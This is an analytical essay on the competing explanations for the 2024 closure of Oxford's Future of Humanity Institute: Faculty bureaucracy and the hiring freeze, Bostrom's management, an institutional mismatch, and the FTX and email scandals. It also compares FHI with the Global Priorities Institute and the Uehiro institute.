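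Bostrom told Ough that the University gave him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Bostrom said he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the University said it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this. But Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions only with its prepared statement, so its silence doesn't confirm Bostrom's account.

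The reason is partly believable. Sandberg also mentions the Faculty's limited administrative capacity, and Ough reports that when Singh left, the Faculty lent FHI only a part-time administrator. But FHI was far smaller in 2024 than in 2019 and should have needed much less administrative support. The freeze had also made it harder for FHI to hire its own administrators, even though its largest funder had been willing to support its operations. If the University had run out of capacity, its own restrictions were probably part of the cause.

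### "Suffocation" and "death by bureaucracy"

The best-known description of FHI's end, "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", is Sandberg's, from the Final Report, and both newspapers quoted it. Sandberg explains it by contrasting FHI's flexible, fast-moving approach with the rigid rules and slow decisions of the organisation around it. This could have happened without anyone wanting FHI to close, although many of his colleagues believed that someone did.

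Some time before late March 2024, Bostrom updated the biography on his website to describe the local faculty bureaucracy as "increasingly stifling". This was an aside in brackets. His main point was that FHI's kind of work now had much broader support and that the institute had "basically served out its purpose".

Bostrom was blunter after the closure. In a statement to the Guardian, which the Oxford Times quotes, he described a growing "pressure to conform" and "a death by bureaucracy". He had mentioned the bureaucracy only in passing in the biography, but now blamed it for FHI's end. He may have held back earlier because he still worked for the University, or he may have wanted to present an ending he could no longer prevent in a good light. Sandberg's view falls somewhere between the two. He thinks FHI could have achieved far more, but is glad that it "did not live past its time".

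Cherwell also attributes the phrase "administrative headwinds" to Bostrom. The phrase appears in the closing statement, which Ord posted, so it may not be Bostrom's own.

Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. He thought the rules of that period were meant "to throw sand into the gears". But few directors would have closed an institute that was at its largest and had just won a record grant. Bostrom had been more hopeful in 2018. In a poem from that year, which Sandberg reprints, he complained of Oxford's "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", but also found "hiding places" in its inefficiency where unusual work could grow.

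Bostrom's feelings about universities had changed by 2024. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) reports that Bostrom called the situation with the Faculty "intolerable", though he spoke gently of the people who worked there. The closure had come as a relief, and he told Ough that he was now "a free man" and had had his "fill of academia".

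## Competing explanations since the closure, 2024–2026

People have blamed four things for the end of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI): obstruction by the Faculty, poor management by Nick Bostrom, a bad fit between the two organisations, and scandal. Many hold more than one of these views. Sandberg, for instance, complained that bureaucracy had suffocated FHI but also listed FHI's own failures. No member of the Faculty is known to have explained the closure in public, so most of the evidence for the Faculty's side also comes from people who worked at FHI.

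### "Oxford killed it"

Carrick Flynn, the administrator who needed 308 emails to release one grant, says "FHI died because Oxford killed it." He describes a years-long struggle in which some operations staff damaged their health and family lives to keep the institute going.

The former staff who told Ough that the freeze was meant to stifle FHI were less sure of the motive. One wondered about jealousy, since academics compete for status and FHI drew more attention than the philosophers around it. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared FHI's last building, told Ough they suspected that a personal grudge lay behind the University's coolness towards effective altruism. Neither offered evidence of a motive.

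The hiring freeze is the best evidence for obstruction. FHI had money and willing recruits, and for about three years the Faculty mostly stopped it from hiring. If the Faculty had only wanted better paperwork, it could have set conditions and lifted the freeze once FHI met them. No such conditions are known, though the freeze eased at times after negotiation, so the two sides must have discussed terms of some kind.

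Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator who set up monthly meetings with the Faculty in 2011, accepts that Oxford behaved "very badly at points". But he thinks its conduct was fairly normal for a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. He adds that Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to work there and benefited from its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh compares the later years to a failing marriage, in which each side saw everything the other did in the worst light. If he is right, FHI's staff judged the Faculty's motives poorly, and the Faculty probably judged theirs no better.

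Some of the stories fit either view. A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* had heard that the University told FHI to remove some plants it had bought, because the University couldn't commit to watering them. If true, that is maddening, but it sounds more like the University was following a rule than plotting against FHI.

### Bostrom's management

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued the opposite on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another user had asked whether the cause was jealousy, reputation or "garden variety incompetence". He replied that he would expect the biggest single cause to be garden variety incompetence by Bostrom in managing relations with the Faculty. He later explained that he had borrowed the phrase from the question and would normally have put it more gently, but he stood by the claim.

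He argues that FHI's admirers confuse intellectual independence with resistance to routine procedure. An institute with strange ideas can protect its research more easily if it is pleasant to deal with in other ways. FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", he wrote, in a line that Ough also quotes. Bostrom was stubborn about things "from expensive cups to fonts" and refused to follow procedures that would hardly have affected the research. These fights wasted both sides' time and used up goodwill that FHI later needed for things that mattered.

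Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected strongly. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI to help build two research centres at Cambridge, and Habryka much preferred Bostrom's approach to theirs. He wrote that other organisations in FHI's position easily become "a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". He couldn't think of a similar institution that had kept its independence for as long as FHI, so he counted its history as a success. He also argued that a conflict like this one tends to force people into visible errors, which would make some of Bostrom's mistakes results of the dispute rather than causes.

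Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded in reply that Bostrom had made some correct decisions that he himself would not have had the courage to stick to. He thought Bostrom's stubbornness had produced both the independence and the administrative trouble, and wished Bostrom had been more selective about it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether Bostrom could have been stubborn about research and easygoing about forms. The 2011 meetings suggest that FHI could do both, at least while somebody else dealt with the Faculty.

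Habryka then spoke privately to other people from FHI, whom he didn't name, and partly changed his mind. He still saw large differences between his outlook and Ó hÉigeartaigh's. But he now had more sympathy for the view that FHI's "lack of empathy and practicality" towards the University had harmed both FHI and the University, and that people should be wary of a one-sided story. Habryka was an outsider, so his change of mind matters mainly as a sign of what those people told him.

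Ó hÉigeartaigh has limits as a witness too. He left FHI long before the freeze, and admits that his frustration may colour his opinion. But he stayed involved, and in 2022 was still working with Oxford to find a solution.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who became a critic of the institute, told Ough that stubbornness is a good quality in a philosopher but less suitable in the head of an institute that had to cope with "a risky landscape that is deeply political". Ough paraphrases her as saying that Bostrom's autocratic leadership overrode the signs that something was wrong. The chapter gives no example of a warning that Bostrom ignored, but Owen Cotton-Barratt had made a similar complaint in his 2021 resignation letter. Cremer also thought that much of FHI's research was poor, but nothing links the quality of the research to the freeze.

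Bostrom was hard to reach. He arrived in the afternoon and worked into the early morning. Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Ough writes that, by all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty.

The admissions in the Final Report are the most telling, because Sandberg mostly takes FHI's side. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. He says it several times made "serious missteps" when communicating with other parts of the University, because it misjudged how they would take a message. He doesn't say what the messages were. He also thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to replace the informal structure of its early years as it grew.

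This explains why relations were bad, but not why the Faculty responded as it did. If Bostrom's management was the problem, the obvious remedy was a new manager, and FHI's own staff discussed appointing a chief executive. The hiring freeze did not improve the management, and it drove away junior researchers who had no part in the quarrel.

### A fish too big for its hole

On the day he handed in his laptop, Sandberg gave an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone having acted badly. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a post on his blog, he compared Oxford to a coral reef of old institutions built on top of one another, with many nooks where colourful fish could hide. FHI was one of these fish, but it "grew too big for its hole" and had to either face the predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. He added that a growing organisation must also build up its relationships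 with its surroundings, which puts some of the blame on FHI.

The two organisations also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough thinks the gap widened as FHI became better known and found donors who attached fewer conditions. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

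FHI and the Faculty also had different ideas about hiring. Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty thought in terms of hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy for 40 years, then replacing them with another teacher of ancient philosophy. FHI wanted to change its research topics as the world changed. According to a former member of Bostrom's team, the Faculty once moved so slowly that FHI lost a recruit.

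One forum user sympathised with Oxford because FHI had begun to mix research with activism, and cited a paper proposing a national institute for biological security. Another replied that academics in the social sciences recommend policies all the time, often far more controversial ones. That is a good answer for Oxford as a whole, but some philosophers may still have wondered why such work belonged in their faculty.

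FHI's growth probably caused more trouble than its opinions did. The Faculty's office had to run an institute that was reportedly larger than the Faculty. The commenter who told the story about the plants had also heard that the trouble came largely from the expansion of the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, because the University disliked hiring so many junior people. The commenter admitted this was gossip, and another user in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called it misleading or only a small part of the story. But it fits the dates, since both groups began in 2017 or 2018 and the freeze followed two or three years later.

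Limited capacity is a much weaker explanation for what happened next. By mid-2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, and the Faculty should have been able to handle at least a few appointments, but it kept the freeze in place. By then it must have had some other reason, such as distrust of FHI's management or a wish to see the institute end.

### The email and the collapse of FTX

Scandal is the easiest explanation to test, because the dates are mostly clear. Ough writes that people from FHI's building were constantly travelling to the Bahamas in the summer of 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported effective altruism, was there planning large donations to work on the long-term future. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November (Ough says October), and it emerged that he had defrauded his customers. Cherwell mentioned the fraud in its report on FHI's closure and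 noted that Bankman-Fried's friend, the philosopher William MacAskill, was closely linked to FHI. Bostrom's 1996 email became public two months after FTX collapsed.

The scandals cannot have started the dispute, because the freeze began about two years before either of them. The Faculty had also reviewed FHI in early 2022, while Bankman-Fried was still admired. Oxford consulted a forum user about FHI's future before the email came out, and the user wrote that relations were already "highly dysfunctional".

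The collapse of FTX and Bostrom's email may have affected how the dispute ended. About a year after FTX collapsed, the Faculty decided to let the remaining contracts lapse. By then, anyone at Oxford who wanted to rescue FHI would have had a harder case to make, and the Faculty of Physics, for example, had more reason to hesitate about taking the institute in. The University reportedly denied that the email played any part, and its investigation had cleared Bostrom. But clearing him also meant that he would go on running FHI, which the Faculty may not have wanted, though nobody has produced evidence that it reasoned this way.

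The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), where effective altruism co-founder MacAskill worked, stayed open for 15 months after FHI closed. GPI would have been a more obvious target if the Faculty had simply wanted to cut its ties with the movement.

### The comparison with GPI

GPI belonged to the same Faculty as FHI, occupied the same building and had some of the same funders, yet GPI could hire and FHI could not. The Faculty therefore had no general ban on hiring by its institutes, and it probably did not object to philanthropic money as such, or to Open Philanthropy in particular.

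The subject matter was not forbidden either. The Global Priorities Institute lists publications on human extinction, AI takeover and digital minds, all of which FHI also studied. One working paper on the list, about economic growth and existential risk, also appears in the Final Report because one of the paper's authors was an intern at FHI.

A forum user suggested that GPI had got round the Faculty by hiring people through an outside charity, the Forethought Foundation. The former FHI researcher who described the freeze disagreed, saying that as far as they knew, most or all of GPI's staff were University employees.

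The comparison cannot show that the Faculty treated FHI fairly, because the two institutes differed in many ways. GPI, the smaller of the two, began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million from two private donors, according to the forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute*. FHI's grant that year was worth up to £13.3 million.

GPI also did research that the Faculty could easily recognise. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and its junior economists went on to places such as Stanford and MIT. Its founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosophy professor, and the economist Eva Vivalt succeeded her. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt expected to keep studying guaranteed income programmes while running it. Bostrom was also an Oxford professor, so rank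 doesn't explain the difference, but FHI, unlike GPI, never changed its director.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested, in the discussion under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, that GPI had "navigated Oxford better". That may be right, or GPI may have faced far fewer difficulties there. The comparison supports both the argument about mismanagement and the argument about a bad fit. Personal dislike of Bostrom within the Faculty would also explain the difference, since people there would have had no reason to obstruct Greaves.

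GPI has since closed as well. Ough described it in 2025 as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but it shut at the end of that July. Its farewell page gives no reason and, unlike FHI's closing statement, contains no complaint about the Faculty. GPI may have run out of money, lost important staff or met the same resistance as FHI. It could hire while FHI's freeze was in place, but it is no longer an example of how to last at Oxford.

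### The Faculty's case

Nobody from the Faculty has set out its case, so this is a reconstruction. If a researcher had been hurt on a trip without a risk assessment, Oxford, as the employer, would have had to explain why there wasn't one. If staff used Gmail for work, Oxford could not easily search their messages in response to a legal request for information. Ough reports both lapses and calls FHI's misdeeds minor, but they would have looked more serious to an administrator who had to answer for them.

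FHI's working hours were a more serious matter. In the Final Report, Bostrom praises Singh's 21- and 22-hour days as part of a heroic effort. British law entitles most workers to 11 hours' rest in every 24, so a responsible employer would have been alarmed. Flynn, who admires Singh, writes that no one should work this hard. Ó hÉigeartaigh left partly because he disliked FHI's habit of praising people for overwork instead of fixing its cause. The Faculty would have shared the blame for any such days during the freeze, since it was stopping FHI from hiring help.

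The Faculty also had to think about the end of the grants, when it would have to deal with dozens of expiring contracts and some long-serving staff might have a claim to permanent jobs. It could reasonably have decided that FHI should stop growing until it had better management. A ban on fundraising might have followed from the same reasoning, because new money would have meant more posts.

This is a decent case for a pause but a poor one for a freeze that lasted until the institute closed, unless FHI refused reasonable terms or the Faculty's review found something much worse than missing forms. The Faculty could settle the question by publishing the review.

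### What Oxford did next

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy. Ough reports that the lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. He assumes that Oxford designed it to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy.

The announcement is hard to reconcile with the lack of "operational bandwidth" that the University reportedly gave Bostrom as its reason for closing FHI, because the Faculty evidently had enough capacity to start a new lab on a similar subject. But the lab might need far less administration than FHI, and the University could have meant that it lacked the capacity only for FHI. Oxford had probably begun planning the lab before FHI closed, although that doesn't prove that the lab was meant to replace FHI.

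Research on AI governance, once the subject of FHI's largest team, also continues at Oxford. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ran a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025 and received 80 submissions, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). The Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding, so its success is better evidence of the University's attitude than of the Faculty's.

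The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's neighbour in its early years, has done best. It became the Uehiro Oxford Institute in October 2024, with money from a Japanese foundation. Its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) describes a year of significant growth, with five new postdoctoral researchers and more administrators. The institute is still in Littlegate House, which it once shared with FHI. Its staff study subjects including AI and brain technology, and have built an online tool to help museums decide whether to return artefacts. The philosopher Thomas Douglas became interim director on 1 October 2026, according to the institute's *New Interim Director for UOI*.

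Oxford's philosophers can therefore coexist with a growing institute that depends on a donor, works across disciplines and tries to influence policy. But the Uehiro institute has other advantages. It teaches a master's degree, which FHI never did, and has had the same patron for many years. Its director until this autumn, the moral philosopher Roger Crisp, also sat on the Humanities Divisional Board, the body above the Faculty. FHI is not known to have had any of its own people on the board.
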